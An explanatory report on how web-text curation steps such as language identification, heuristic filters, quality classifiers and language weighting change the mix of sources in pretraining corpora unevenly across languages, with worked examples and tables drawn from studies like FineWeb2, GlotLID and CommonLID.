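# How pretraining data curation shapes language models' values unevenly across languages

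## What happens to web text before a model is trained on it?

Pretraining data curation is the selection and cleaning of the text from which a large language model first learns. The model learns to predict the next word by training on trillions of words, most of which now come from the open web. Raw web pages contain menus, advertising and spam, and many are copies of one another, so developers sort the pages by language, remove duplicates and discard whatever they judge to be low quality. Usually only a small fraction of the original text remains.

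Developers worked out most of these steps on English text. In other languages the same step can remove different kinds of pages, so a model may learn Swahili from a different mix of news, forums, reference works and scripture than it learns English from. A separate question, which is harder to test, is whether this difference makes the model's answers lean towards different moral or political positions in different languages.

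### One page through the pipeline

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and makes the archive free to use. It releases a new crawl about once a month, and by its count the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, so languages are unequally represented even before anyone filters the data.

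Suppose that one page in the archive is a thread on a Bosnian parents' forum about whether state schools should teach religion. It arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page, and a program called an extractor has to separate the conversation from the menus and adverts around it. The choice of extractor affects which pages end up in the training data. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same English crawl data, then filtered and deduplicated each output in the same way. Of all the pages that survived, only 39% survived under more than one extractor. The resulting models scored about the same on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the difference. One of the three extractors, jusText, sorts blocks of text by features such as length and density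 of links, and tends to keep full sentences. Another, trafilatura, is designed to keep lists and comments as well. A thread full of one-line replies plausibly fares worse under jusText, though Li and colleagues studied only English and did not examine forums separately.

The next step is language identification (LID). Software labels the page with a language and a confidence score, and the developer drops pages that score below some threshold. Bosnian is so similar to Croatian, Serbian and Montenegrin that the software may well mislabel it. A Bosnian forum thread labelled as Croatian still reaches the model, but it counts towards the Croatian corpus instead of the Bosnian one.

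Deduplication groups near-identical pages and keeps one from each group. Our thread is unique, so it passes. If forty sites have copied a news agency story, only one copy is kept, although some developers then apply rehydration, which repeats certain pages in training based on how many copies the software found. Heuristic filters are cruder and apply fixed rules on things like page length, repeated lines or the share of lines that end in punctuation. People typing on their phones often break these rules. Blocklists remove pages that contain a listed word or come from a listed site.

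If the thread is still there, the developer may score it with a quality classifier, a trained model that ranks pages so that only the top share is kept. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages, using exam questions and instruction-style answers as examples of good text and random web pages for contrast. They wanted pages that were structured and rich in knowledge. A thread of parents arguing is unlikely to be either, even though it might teach a model what Bosnian parents think.

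Pipelines differ in whether they deduplicate or filter first. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated before filtering when they built *FineWeb2*, a corpus of over 1,000 languages that is the standard example of a modern pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI filtered first for its open English-language model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports unusually full counts of what remained after each stage.

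| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After heuristic rules and an English-only language filter | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| After deduplication | 9.7 billion | 4% |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion | 1% |

The first big drop includes every page in another language, so it overstates how much English text the rules remove. Still, only about one document in eighty was used in training. The last row also reflects choices about subject matter. The developers trained many tiny models on different mixes of topics, checked which mixes did best on their benchmarks, and ended up with a much larger share of science and software than the web has.

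A multilingual model needs one more step, language weighting, because the developer must decide how much text to draw from each language. Drawing in proportion to what is available leaves small languages almost invisible. The common remedy is temperature sampling, for which *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives this formula:

p(l) = n(l)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ n(k)^(1/τ)

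Here p(l) is the share of training text in language l, n(l) is the number of words available in it, the sum runs over every language k in the mix, and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 each language's share matches its share of the available words, and as τ grows the shares become more equal.

Developers choose very different values of τ. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of models for Southeast Asia, English would have made up 94.3% of the training mix at τ = 1. The study used τ = 1.21, which lowered that share only to 89.7%. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which covers up to 200 languages, reports an exponent of 0.3, equivalent to a τ of about 3.3. At that setting, a language with a thousand times as much text as another supplies only about eight times as much training data.

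Another method, UniMax, aims for equal amounts of text in each language but limits how many times a small language's text is repeated. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) set the limit at six passes. Training used the Swedish and Persian text once, the Estonian text about four and a half times, and the text of the smallest languages six times.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares language-sampling temperatures by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The higher temperature improved predictions in the low-resource language (one with little usable text online) but worsened them in the high-resource ones. For the question of values, the important property of language weighting is that it multiplies everything in a language by the same number. It changes how much Bosnian is in the training data, but not the proportions of news, forums and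 sermons within Bosnian.

### Base models, post-training and expressed values

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it. Developers then post-train it on sample instructions with good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on reasoning tasks that reward a correct result. Pretraining took over 90% of the computing power spent on *Olmo 3*, but that share is a poor guide to its influence, because people use the post-trained chatbot and post-training works directly on how it answers. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make answers helpful and harmless, narrows the range of values that models express. Differences between languages that came from the pretraining text could therefore shrink before users see them. Post-training could also introduce new differences,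 so tests on base models are more informative about curation, even though base models are harder to question.

In psychology, "values" are lasting beliefs about what matters that guide a person's conduct across situations. For a model, "expressed values" can mean only the moral, political and social positions that its answers favour, as measured by a stated test. This definition leaves open whether the model believes anything. It also makes every finding depend on the test used, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* raises doubts about whether the values that models express have the stability across situations that theories of human values assume.

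A typical test has two stages. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), the researchers prompted models in different languages to produce the replies that people might give to a survey on some topic. A second language model then labelled each reply as for or against, and the balance between the two became the score for that topic and language. The researchers preferred this to asking a model outright whether it supports something, which earlier work had found inadequate. However, any errors the second model makes in a language can affect the scores for that language.

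That study, like most of the field, used language as a rough proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. The training corpora have the same weakness. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) built a separate collection of European Portuguese partly because multilingual datasets tend to blur the regional variants of a language. Country is also a rough proxy because, as *CuBEs* (2026) acknowledges, people within one country differ by class, gender, religion and ethnicity. Researchers keep using language mostly because it is always present in a prompt, while users seldom mention their country or background. So if a model gives more conservative answers in Portuguese than in English, that is a finding about Portuguese prompts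 and not yet evidence about Brazilians.

### How curation changes a source mix

The source mix is the share of a language's corpus that comes from each kind of site: news, religious, encyclopedic, commercial, personal and so on. A simple model shows how the pipeline can change it. For each kind of source,

final weight ∝ crawled pages × share that LID assigns correctly × share that filters keep × number of repeats

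The third factor covers both heuristic rules and quality classifiers. The last factor is the average number of times a surviving page appears in training. Deduplication can lower this number below one, and rehydration can raise it above one. Each source's share of the mix is its weight divided by the total weight for the language.

Take an invented language with 100 crawled pages, in which every surviving page appears once.

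| Source | Crawled pages | LID keeps | Filters keep, of the rest | Final weight | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 50 | 40% | 30% | 6 | 50% | 18% |
| News | 30 | 80% | 70% | 16.8 | 30% | 49% |
| Religious | 20 | 95% | 60% | 11.4 | 20% | 33% |

In this example, forums fall from half of the language's text to less than a fifth, and religious text rises from a fifth to a third. Nobody set out to favour religion, and the filters remove a larger share of religious pages than of news pages. Religious text gains share because 57% of it gets through both steps, compared with an average of 34% for the language. Forums lose share because their slang causes the language identifier to misclassify pages and then breaks the filters' rules, so the losses compound. If rehydration then included each religious page three times and every other page once, religious text would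 make up 60% of the corpus.

In a second invented language with the same 100 pages, LID keeps 90% of every source and the filters keep half of what is left from each. The weights are 22.5, 13.5 and 9, so the mix is still 50%, 30% and 20%. It would also stay the same if the pipeline discarded 99% of every source. A low retention rate (the share of pages that survives a step) therefore doesn't prove that the mix is distorted. Proving that requires retention rates by source, which few developers publish.

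The formula counts pages, although a long sermon contains more training text than a short post, and it ignores pages in other languages that LID lets in by mistake. But its central idea holds up on real data, at least in English. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a large English corpus by topic and format, then examined what two quality classifiers kept. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu, which scores them for educational value, cut comment sections from 8.3% of the corpus to 4.4% and personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2%. It raised encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and pages on religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. The other classifier raised religion only to 5.7%, and it increased comment sections to 12.4%. So for some kinds of page, whether quality filtering raises or lowers their share depends on the classifier.

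Wettig and colleagues also trained a model on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same topic and format proportions that FineWeb-Edu produced. This alone recovered 84% of the classifier's average benchmark gain (the figure for the second classifier was 35%). Changing the mix can evidently alter what a model learns, but these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning and don't measure values.

The first factor in the formula, the crawled pages, deserves as much attention as the filters, because languages differ in what their speakers put online. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled the web in seven South Slavic languages with essentially one pipeline and labelled each text's genre with an automatic classifier. News made up more than 70% of texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, against 30–40% in Croatian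 and Slovenian. Forums made up 10–13% in Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian and under 5% in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin. Some of this variation may come from the pipeline, which also removed duplicates and short texts, but much of it probably reflects what is online in each language. Separating the two causes would require comparing the pages before and after each step of the pipeline.

The claim that curation shapes values unevenly across languages thus depends on two other claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that curation favors some kinds of sources over others, to a degree that varies by language. The second is that the resulting mix of sources affects the values a model expresses. For example, training on more scripture and fewer forum threads in a language must change how the model answers moral and political questions in that language, and the change must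 not come from post-training or from what the model learned in English.

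## Which pages does language identification count as a given language?

Language identification mistakenly lets pages in other languages into a language's corpus and misses pages that belong there. Some of the missed pages, like the Bosnian forum thread, still reach the model under another language's label, and the rest never reach it.

### How software turns letters into a label

Most LID tools that can handle a whole crawl look at short runs of letters, known as character n-grams. For example, the Swahili word *habari* ("news") contains the three-letter runs "hab", "aba", "bar" and "ari". Some runs are common in Swahili and rare in English, and the software learns which ones from labelled examples, without a dictionary or grammar rules.

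The most popular design is fastText, an open-source text classifier. In training, it assigns each word and n-gram a vector, which is a list of numbers. To label a page, it averages the vectors of everything on the page into one vector, x. It then multiplies x by a set of weights, w, for each language to get that language's score. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

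P(l) = exp(w(l)·x) ÷ Σ exp(w(k)·x)

Here P(l) is the probability of language l, and the sum runs over every language k that the classifier covers. The language with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the confidence score. If that score falls below the developer's threshold, the label becomes "undetermined". *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) presents a fastText classifier of the same name, trained on 1,832 languages using runs of two to five letters. CLD3, an older Google tool for 107 languages, uses runs of one to three letters and passes them through a small neural network, but it also produces a confidence score.

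fastText averages over a page's n-grams, so borrowed words lower the page's score for its main language. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, Swahili and English. Each Swahili n-gram scores Swahili two points above English, and each English n-gram scores it two points below. A page of pure Swahili gets a Swahili probability of 88%. If a third of the n-grams come from English loanwords, Swahili's lead shrinks to 0.67 points and its probability to 66%. The developers of mC4, an early multilingual corpus, set a threshold of 70% for every language. They would have kept the first page and dropped the second, though a Swahili speaker might call both Swahili.

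The classifier gives probabilities only for the languages on its list. A page in any other language either scores low for every listed language and is discarded, or resembles one closely enough to be given its label. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) call an unlisted language that is mistaken for a listed one an "out-of-model cousin". They had trained a classifier on Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in the Cyrillic alphabet, and most of the "Uyghur" text it collected was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Smaller languages often have no label of their own. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) notes that existing multilingual tools either ignore Romansh, which about 40,000 people in Switzerland speak, or treat its varieties as one language.

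A missing label can also skew a corpus's mix of sources. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that the developers of HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual corpus, used an earlier version of the OpenLID classifier that had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in the Latin alphabet. Latin script is common in private messages and in public writing outside government. Manual inspection showed that half of the "Bosnian" corpus was Serbian in Latin script. This probably left the Serbian corpus with too much official text and too little private writing, although Fedorova and colleagues counted only the wrong labels and not the kinds of page that received them.

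The same corpus had what its developers called a "trash bin" language. The classifier had to assign a language to computer code, garbled text and languages not on its list, and it labelled much of this material as Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. Newer classifiers have special labels for such material. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID for FineWeb2 partly because it has labels for noise and unsupported scripts, and partly because it covers many languages. On their benchmarks, GlotLID did better than an older fastText classifier in the languages with the most text but slightly worse in those with less.

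### When one page in 100,000 is in the language

Suppose one web page in 100,000 is in a certain language. A classifier correctly labels 95% of those pages as being in the language (its recall), but it also gives that label to 0.01% of all other pages (its false-positive rate). In a crawl of 10 million pages, 100 are in the language, and the classifier finds 95 of them. It also mislabels about 1,000 of the others. The resulting corpus has roughly 1,095 pages, and only about 9% of them are in the language.

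Caswell and colleagues gave the general formula, which later work on LID has taken up:

precision = x·r ÷ (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

The precision of a language label is the share of pages given that label that are actually in the language. It depends on the language's share of the web and on the classifier's recall and false-positive rate. In one paper's example, 10,000 pages out of 100 billion are in the language, and the classifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Less than 0.1% of the resulting corpus is actually in the language.

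This doesn't show up on standard tests because they contain about the same number of sentences in every language. Caswell and colleagues built a classifier for 224 languages whose median F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, was 96.8 on such a test. They ran it on about 100 billion web documents and then asked speakers of 17 of the languages, or of closely related ones, to check samples. For the median language, about 5% of the sentences labeled as that language were actually in it. The share was 99% for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, because no other language uses its script, and 2% for Swiss German.

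Kargaran and colleagues isolated the effect of language size by testing one classifier, GlotLID, on different mixes of languages. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is closely related to Tibetan. In a test with equal amounts of both, 91% of the sentences that GlotLID labelled Dzongkha were in fact Dzongkha. The researchers then counted every Tibetan sentence 100 times, to imitate a web with far more Tibetan than Dzongkha, and the figure fell to 9%. For Spanish, the figure rose from 34% in a balanced test to 99% when Spanish was one of the over-counted languages. A single tool with fixed error rates can therefore produce a clean Spanish corpus and a Dzongkha corpus that is mostly mislabelled.

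False positives also tend to cluster in particular kinds of text. Half of what the 2020 crawl collected as Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because several n-grams in "essay" are very common in Oromo. Most of the "Chechen" was Russian with a space between every letter. A model trained on that Oromo corpus would learn rather little about what Oromo speakers think, because half the text is English. That is a problem for any later claim about the values the model expresses in Oromo, but it is different from a bias towards one group of Oromo speakers over another.

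### Thresholds and word lists in FineWeb2

Raising the confidence threshold removes many false positives, at the cost of some genuine pages. mC4 used one threshold for all languages, but classifiers are habitually more confident in some languages than in others. Penedo and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language in FineWeb2:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

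The rule takes the median confidence score of all pages with a given language label and subtracts one standard deviation of those scores. It raises any result below 0.3 to 0.3 and lowers any result above 0.9 to 0.9. The effects differ greatly between languages. The removal figures below come from the nearest thresholds that the developers tested.

| Language | Threshold from the rule | Labelled pages removed |
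|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.90 | 3–5% |
| Arabic | 0.88 | about 5% |
| French | 0.82 | 12–15% |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 15–20% |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 20–25% |
| Telugu | 0.70 | about 25% |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 64% |

Swahili has the most lenient threshold and still loses nearly two thirds of its pages, though many of the removed pages were presumably never in Swahili. The developers trained a small model on the pages left at each of eight thresholds, and the average benchmark score rose from 8.8% with no threshold to 10.9% at 0.3. They describe a threshold of around 0.3 as the best for Swahili, although the highest score, 11.6%, came at 0.544, which removed 70% of pages. That 0.7-point difference could easily be noise, since moving the threshold from 0.075 to 0.098 removed only another 5% of pages but lowered the score by a full point.

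The benchmarks covered knowledge, reading and common sense, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure bias or diversity. A threshold can improve those scores and still remove more forum posts than news articles. To find out whether the Swahili threshold did this, somebody would have to pick out the genuine Swahili in the discarded 64% and compare its sources with those of the pages that were kept.

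For smaller languages, the threshold was often not enough. The developers had noticed that language identification labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, which about a million people in Ghana speak. Most of it was English and German. A filter that looks for common Dagbani words should have caught this, but its word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later. With a cleaned list, the filter removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

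They added a further word-list step for contaminated languages. It relies on words that are distinctive of a language, which the developers picked out with a measure they call affinity:

affinity(t, l) = uses of word t in language l ÷ uses of word t in all languages

Words with an affinity above 0.85 for a language go on that language's list. The language's contamination score is the share of its pages that contain none of the listed words. About a third of some 1,900 languages scored above 10%, and for those the pipeline removes every page without a listed word unless the web address indicates the language. For Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English, the pipeline can keep such a page if its address contains "naija" or ends in ".ng".

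Native speakers checked 2,000 pages in each of three languages. The word lists raised precision from 69% to 95% in Bavarian and from 2% to 27% in Gilaki, a language of northern Iran. In Moroccan Arabic, precision rose only from 1.75% to 4%, and the filter removed 11% of the genuine pages. Penedo and colleagues blame this on the classifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly. Caswell and colleagues had already found that word lists work best when the intruding text is in an unrelated language. Their lists raised precision in Oromo from 5% to about 80% but left it at 2% in Swiss German, which closely resembles German.

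FineWeb2's word lists come from the same collection of texts that trained GlotLID, so filtering with them may remove genuine pages with unusual spelling and informal vocabulary more often than pages that resemble those texts. One matching word is enough to keep a page, so the bias may be small for long pages. The three audits did not break down the lost pages by source.

### From clean text to web text

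Developers usually test language identification (LID) on tidy prose. The most popular test set, FLORES+, consists of sentences from Wikimedia articles that professional translators have translated into more than 200 language varieties. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) uses text from real web pages instead. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, looked at pages from Common Crawl and an existing web corpus and highlighted the passages in languages they knew. The test set contains 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, and each line is labelled with its dominant language.

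The table compares eight LID systems on the two tests. Each figure is a system's average F1 over the languages it has a label for, with the number of those languages in brackets.

| System | FLORES+ (clean) | CommonLID (web) |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText, version from Meta's translation project | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
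| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

Every system did worse on web text, and GlotLID dropped by 28 points. For example, it labelled an English list of tags for Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an Uzbek page of birthday text messages, with some Russian mixed in, as Hausa. CLD2, an old Google tool trained on web pages, had the best average on the web test, which suggests that the kind of text a classifier is trained on matters a good deal.

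Messier text is only one cause of the drop. The two tests also cover different languages, and CommonLID's average gives each variety equal weight, even though some have very few lines (four have only one) and Uzbek has 43,189. A few false positives can sharply lower the score for a language with a single line.

A different problem probably makes the scores too high. The researchers could not ask volunteers to search random web pages for a rare language, so they used existing LID tools to pick the candidates. A Ligurian page so informal that every tool missed it had almost no chance of entering the test. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the set towards genres the tools already handle. They also removed short and noisy pages before anyone saw them. The test can therefore reveal wrong labels on the pages that LID finds, but it is a poor measure of how many pages LID misses,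 and the missed pages matter most for the source mix.

Bigger models have not easily solved the problem. In the same study, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, scored 70.3 across 1,351 languages, against 90.0 for GlotLID. Speed is also an obstacle. On the same laptop processor, GlotLID labelled about 3,100 lines a second, while AfroLID, which uses the transformer design behind modern language models, labelled 66. Developers who have billions of pages to label tend to choose the faster option.

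### Why classifiers favour religious pages

A classifier needs training text whose language is certain. For this reason, when Kargaran and colleagues built GlotLID, they mostly avoided web crawls and drew on sources such as Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks and religious texts, including Bible translations and material from Jehovah's Witnesses. This was sensible, but the Bible exists in over a thousand languages, unlike most of the other sources. According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the Bible is GlotLID's only training text for most rare languages.

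In those languages, the classifier can't distinguish what is typical of the language from what is typical of scripture. It treats words for prophets, shepherds and sacrifices as evidence of the language, so a sermon, which has plenty of them, gets a high confidence score. A page about repairing phones has few of these words and many terms from English or French, which pull the average towards English or French. At any given threshold, a larger share of sermons than of phone-repair pages should therefore pass the filter.

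The effect on the source mix depends on how much more often LID keeps religious pages than other pages, which none of these studies measured. The existing evidence is less direct. GlotLID's average F1 is 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages and 68.6 on web text in 96, but the Bible score is inflated because the test overlaps with GlotLID's training data. Results for Tetum, spoken in Timor-Leste, are stronger evidence. GlotLID did well on Tetum text from its own sources but recognised none of the sentences in the Tetum translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kargaran and colleagues think the most likely reason is the change in the type of text.

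Most of FineWeb2's small corpora consist largely of Bible and Wikipedia pages, which fits the same explanation. But many small languages also have little other text online, and Penedo and colleagues mention both explanations without separating them. Retraining the same classifier on a balanced set of texts and running it over the same crawl would show how much of the skew comes from LID. Languages such as French or Turkish should hardly be affected, because classifiers have plenty of secular text to learn from. So if LID pushes models towards religious values, it should do so mainly in languages with very little text, where a multilingual model also relies most on what it has learned from other languages.

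### Dialects, mixed languages and informal writing

Language identification (LID) gives each page one label from a fixed list, and a lot of ordinary writing doesn't fit. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases, gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Such text tends to be labeled as the larger language, but web corpora often also contain text in the larger language labeled as the smaller one.

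Arabic has the same difficulty on a bigger scale. In a balanced test that included several Arabic varieties, only 18% of the sentences that GlotLID labelled Standard Arabic were Standard Arabic, and Najdi, a dialect of central Arabia, accounted for the most errors. People also struggle to tell the varieties apart, and more than half of the label disagreements among CommonLID's volunteers were between two kinds of Arabic. For OpenLID-v3, Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into a single label. This keeps the classifier from splitting its confidence on a dialect page among several labels, but a developer who sees only "Arabic" can't tell whether the corpus contains much Moroccan or Egyptian writing, or give either of them more weight.

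Most pipelines put people who mix languages at a disadvantage. FineWeb2 gives each page one label, so a conversation half in Swahili and half in English counts as one or the other, or as neither if its score is below the threshold. Caswell and colleagues labelled each sentence separately but kept only those that matched the most common label on the page, so they would have dropped an English sentence from a mostly Swahili page. They accepted the possible loss of text from multilingual pages because the data was much noisier without this filter.

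The best evidence on informal writing comes from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Fedorova and colleagues examined samples of sentences from parliamentary debates that their classifiers had mislabelled. In 22% of these errors the sentence was colloquial or ungrammatical, often a long run-on with no punctuation, and the software frequently labelled such sentences as not language at all. Some Croatian speakers, especially older ones, still use vocabulary from the former shared standard, Serbo-Croatian, and this accounted for 36% of the sampled cases in which Croatian was labelled as Bosnian. A corpus could lose some text from older and less formal speakers in this way, but these figures are shares of errors and don't measure how often the software labelled such speakers correctly.

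The researchers also tested OpenLID-v3 on tweets, grouped by user. It correctly identified 31% of the users who wrote Serbian in Latin script, compared with 54% of the Serbian sentences from parliament. For Croatian, the figures were 55% and 79%. Bosnian scored higher on tweets, at 76% compared with 48%, apparently because the classifier tended to label informal text from the whole region as Bosnian. The test had only about 120 users, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

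A common way to clean a corpus is to keep a page only if two classifiers agree on its label. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and it gave the fewest false positives on their general tests. The developers of HPLT 4.0 adopted it. On the parliamentary data, the agreement rule kept 77% of Croatian sentences, 35% of Bosnian and 29% of Serbian. On the tweets, the two classifiers never agreed, so the rule would have discarded every user in all three languages.

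This is as close as these studies come to measuring how LID changes a mix of sources. It kept some of the parliamentary text and none of the tweets. Fedorova and colleagues advise caution when using the method on closely related languages. They also worry that demand for models that write correct standard language will cause the field to lose text in smaller varieties, and some cultural knowledge with it. Politicians and Twitter users plausibly differ in their opinions as well as their grammar, but none of these studies compared the views in the kept and discarded text, or trained a model on each.

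## What do rules and word lists remove in different languages?

After sorting pages by language, developers use heuristic filters and blocklists to discard the ones that look like junk. Engineers tuned most of these rules on English pages, so in another language the same rule can delete most of the text or almost none of it.

### Punctuation, spaces and common words

C4 is an English corpus that Google researchers built from a single crawl in April 2019. They deleted every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark, which removes menus and buttons. The rule does not work for Thai, which usually has no such mark, or for Hindi, which traditionally ends a sentence with a vertical bar. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) extended the corpus to 101 languages as mC4, dropped the rule, and required each page to have at least three lines of 200 characters or more.

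The replacement rule is stricter on Chinese than on English, because two hundred characters is a couple of sentences in English but a long paragraph in Chinese. It also tends to remove conversations in any language. The Bosnian thread about religion in schools would survive only if it contained three long posts. *IT5* (2022), which describes a model for Italian, attributes mC4's lower quality to the loss of rules like the punctuation one. It cites an audit in which 16% of sampled pages had the wrong language label and 11% contained no real language. A punctuation rule might have caught some of the pages with no real language, but it would have done little about wrong labels.

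Rules about words need software that can tell where a word ends. A popular set of English rules rejects pages with fewer than 50 words or an average word length outside 3 to 10 characters. Thai puts spaces between phrases, not words, so a program that splits text at the spaces would treat each phrase as one long word and reject a good article. Chinese text falls below the 3-character minimum even when the software splits words correctly, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters.

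When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2, they collected word splitters for as many languages as they could. For most of the others, they used one from a related language, so Sicilian is split as if it were Italian. They kept the 50-word minimum for every language, although Turkish often uses one word where English uses several, so a Turkish page needs more content to pass than an English page.

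Another common rule requires a page to contain at least two stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". A page without any is probably a price list or in a different language. Translating the English list works badly because, for example, "the" can be "der", "die" or "das" in German. Penedo and colleagues instead took every word above a certain frequency in each language's Wikipedia. This method went wrong for Dagbani, whose Wikipedia turned out to be full of English.

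How much these rules matter depends on how far a language is from English. *Cabrita* (2023), a project on Portuguese language models, counted how many pages in the Portuguese part of mC4 broke each of its rules. About 22% broke at least one, mostly by being short. Sixteen percent had fewer than 200 different words, and 10% had fewer than 50 words in total. The word-length rule caught 1.3% of pages and the stopword rule 1.1%, so Portuguese is evidently close enough to English for those two rules to do little harm. Comments and personal posts tend to be short, so the rules may have removed them most often, but the counts do not distinguish between kinds of page.

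### Carrying a threshold over from English

Nobody can tune every rule by hand for a thousand languages. Penedo and colleagues tried five ways of deriving a new limit from the English one. Suppose that average word length on English pages has a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 2, and that the English rule rejects any page with an average above 10. In another language the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is again 2. If both follow a bell curve, the methods give these results:

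| Method | How it sets the limit | New limit | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Keeps the English value | 10 | 16% |
| MeanStd | Goes the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English | 13 | 0.6% |
| Quantile | Removes the same share of pages as in English | 13 | 0.6% |
| 10Tail | Removes the most extreme 10% of pages | 10.6 | 10% |
| MedianRatio | Multiplies the English value by the ratio of the two medians | 16 | Almost none |

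MeanStd and Quantile give the same result here only because the two curves have the same shape, which is rare for real languages. The limit also depends on which pages the developer measures. Penedo and colleagues calculated limits separately from Wikipedia and from raw Common Crawl text.

They then tested the methods on three groups of rules in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each combination, they filtered the data and trained a small model on 29 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). They trained 207 models in total and ranked them by their benchmark scores. They skipped any method that would have deleted more than 75% of the text in some language with a single rule, or that would have deleted nothing. The unchanged English values failed this check in two of the three groups. In the third, which covers repetition,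 the English values did better than no filtering but ranked last among the six methods tested.

| Group of rules | Best method | Its average rank | Average rank without filtering | Text removed by best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks and end punctuation | 10Tail, from Wikipedia | 3.0 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Word length, letters and symbols | Quantile, from Wikipedia | 3.2 | 6.3 | 47% |
| Repeated lines and phrases | MeanStd, from Common Crawl | 2.2 | 6.2 | 26% |

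No filtering method was best in every language, and some of the gaps between methods are small enough to be noise. Filtering clearly helped overall. In longer training runs, the average French score rose from 18.0% to 21.9% when the developers added the chosen filters. But filtering did not improve every skill. In Turkish, the overall score rose from 19.3% to 20.7%, while reading comprehension fell from 17.8% to 15.5%.

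As with the confidence thresholds, these benchmarks measure capability, so a method could score well even if it removed much of a language's personal writing. This is a real possibility because two of the three winning methods take their limits from Wikipedia. 10Tail sets each limit to discard only a tenth of Wikipedia, yet the line-break and punctuation rules removed 40% of the web text. Pages laid out like encyclopedia articles pass easily, but chat, poetry and lists of short replies presumably don't. For languages without a Wikipedia, the developers used the texts that trained GlotLID. In many rare languages that means the Bible, so the limits may define a normal page as one that resembles scripture.

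Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, argue that fixed thresholds can't cope with this much variety and propose anomaly detection instead. They measure eight features of each page, including its word count, its shares of stopwords and offensive words, and how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then splits the pages repeatedly at random values of these features. An unusual page ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score:

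score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the page, and c is the average for a sample of that size. The pipeline drops pages that score above a cut-off. Shen and colleagues report better benchmark results with the filtered corpus than with other multilingual corpora. But unusual pages aren't necessarily bad. In a language whose online text is mostly news, such as Bosnian, a forum thread may be the anomaly, and dropping it would make the corpus even less varied.

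### The C4 word list

The blocklist used to filter C4 came from Shutterstock, a photo library that used it to keep unwanted words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for inclusion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledges that the answer varies between cultures and languages. Leaving a word out of search suggestions has little effect, but C4's developers deleted every page that contained a listed word even once.

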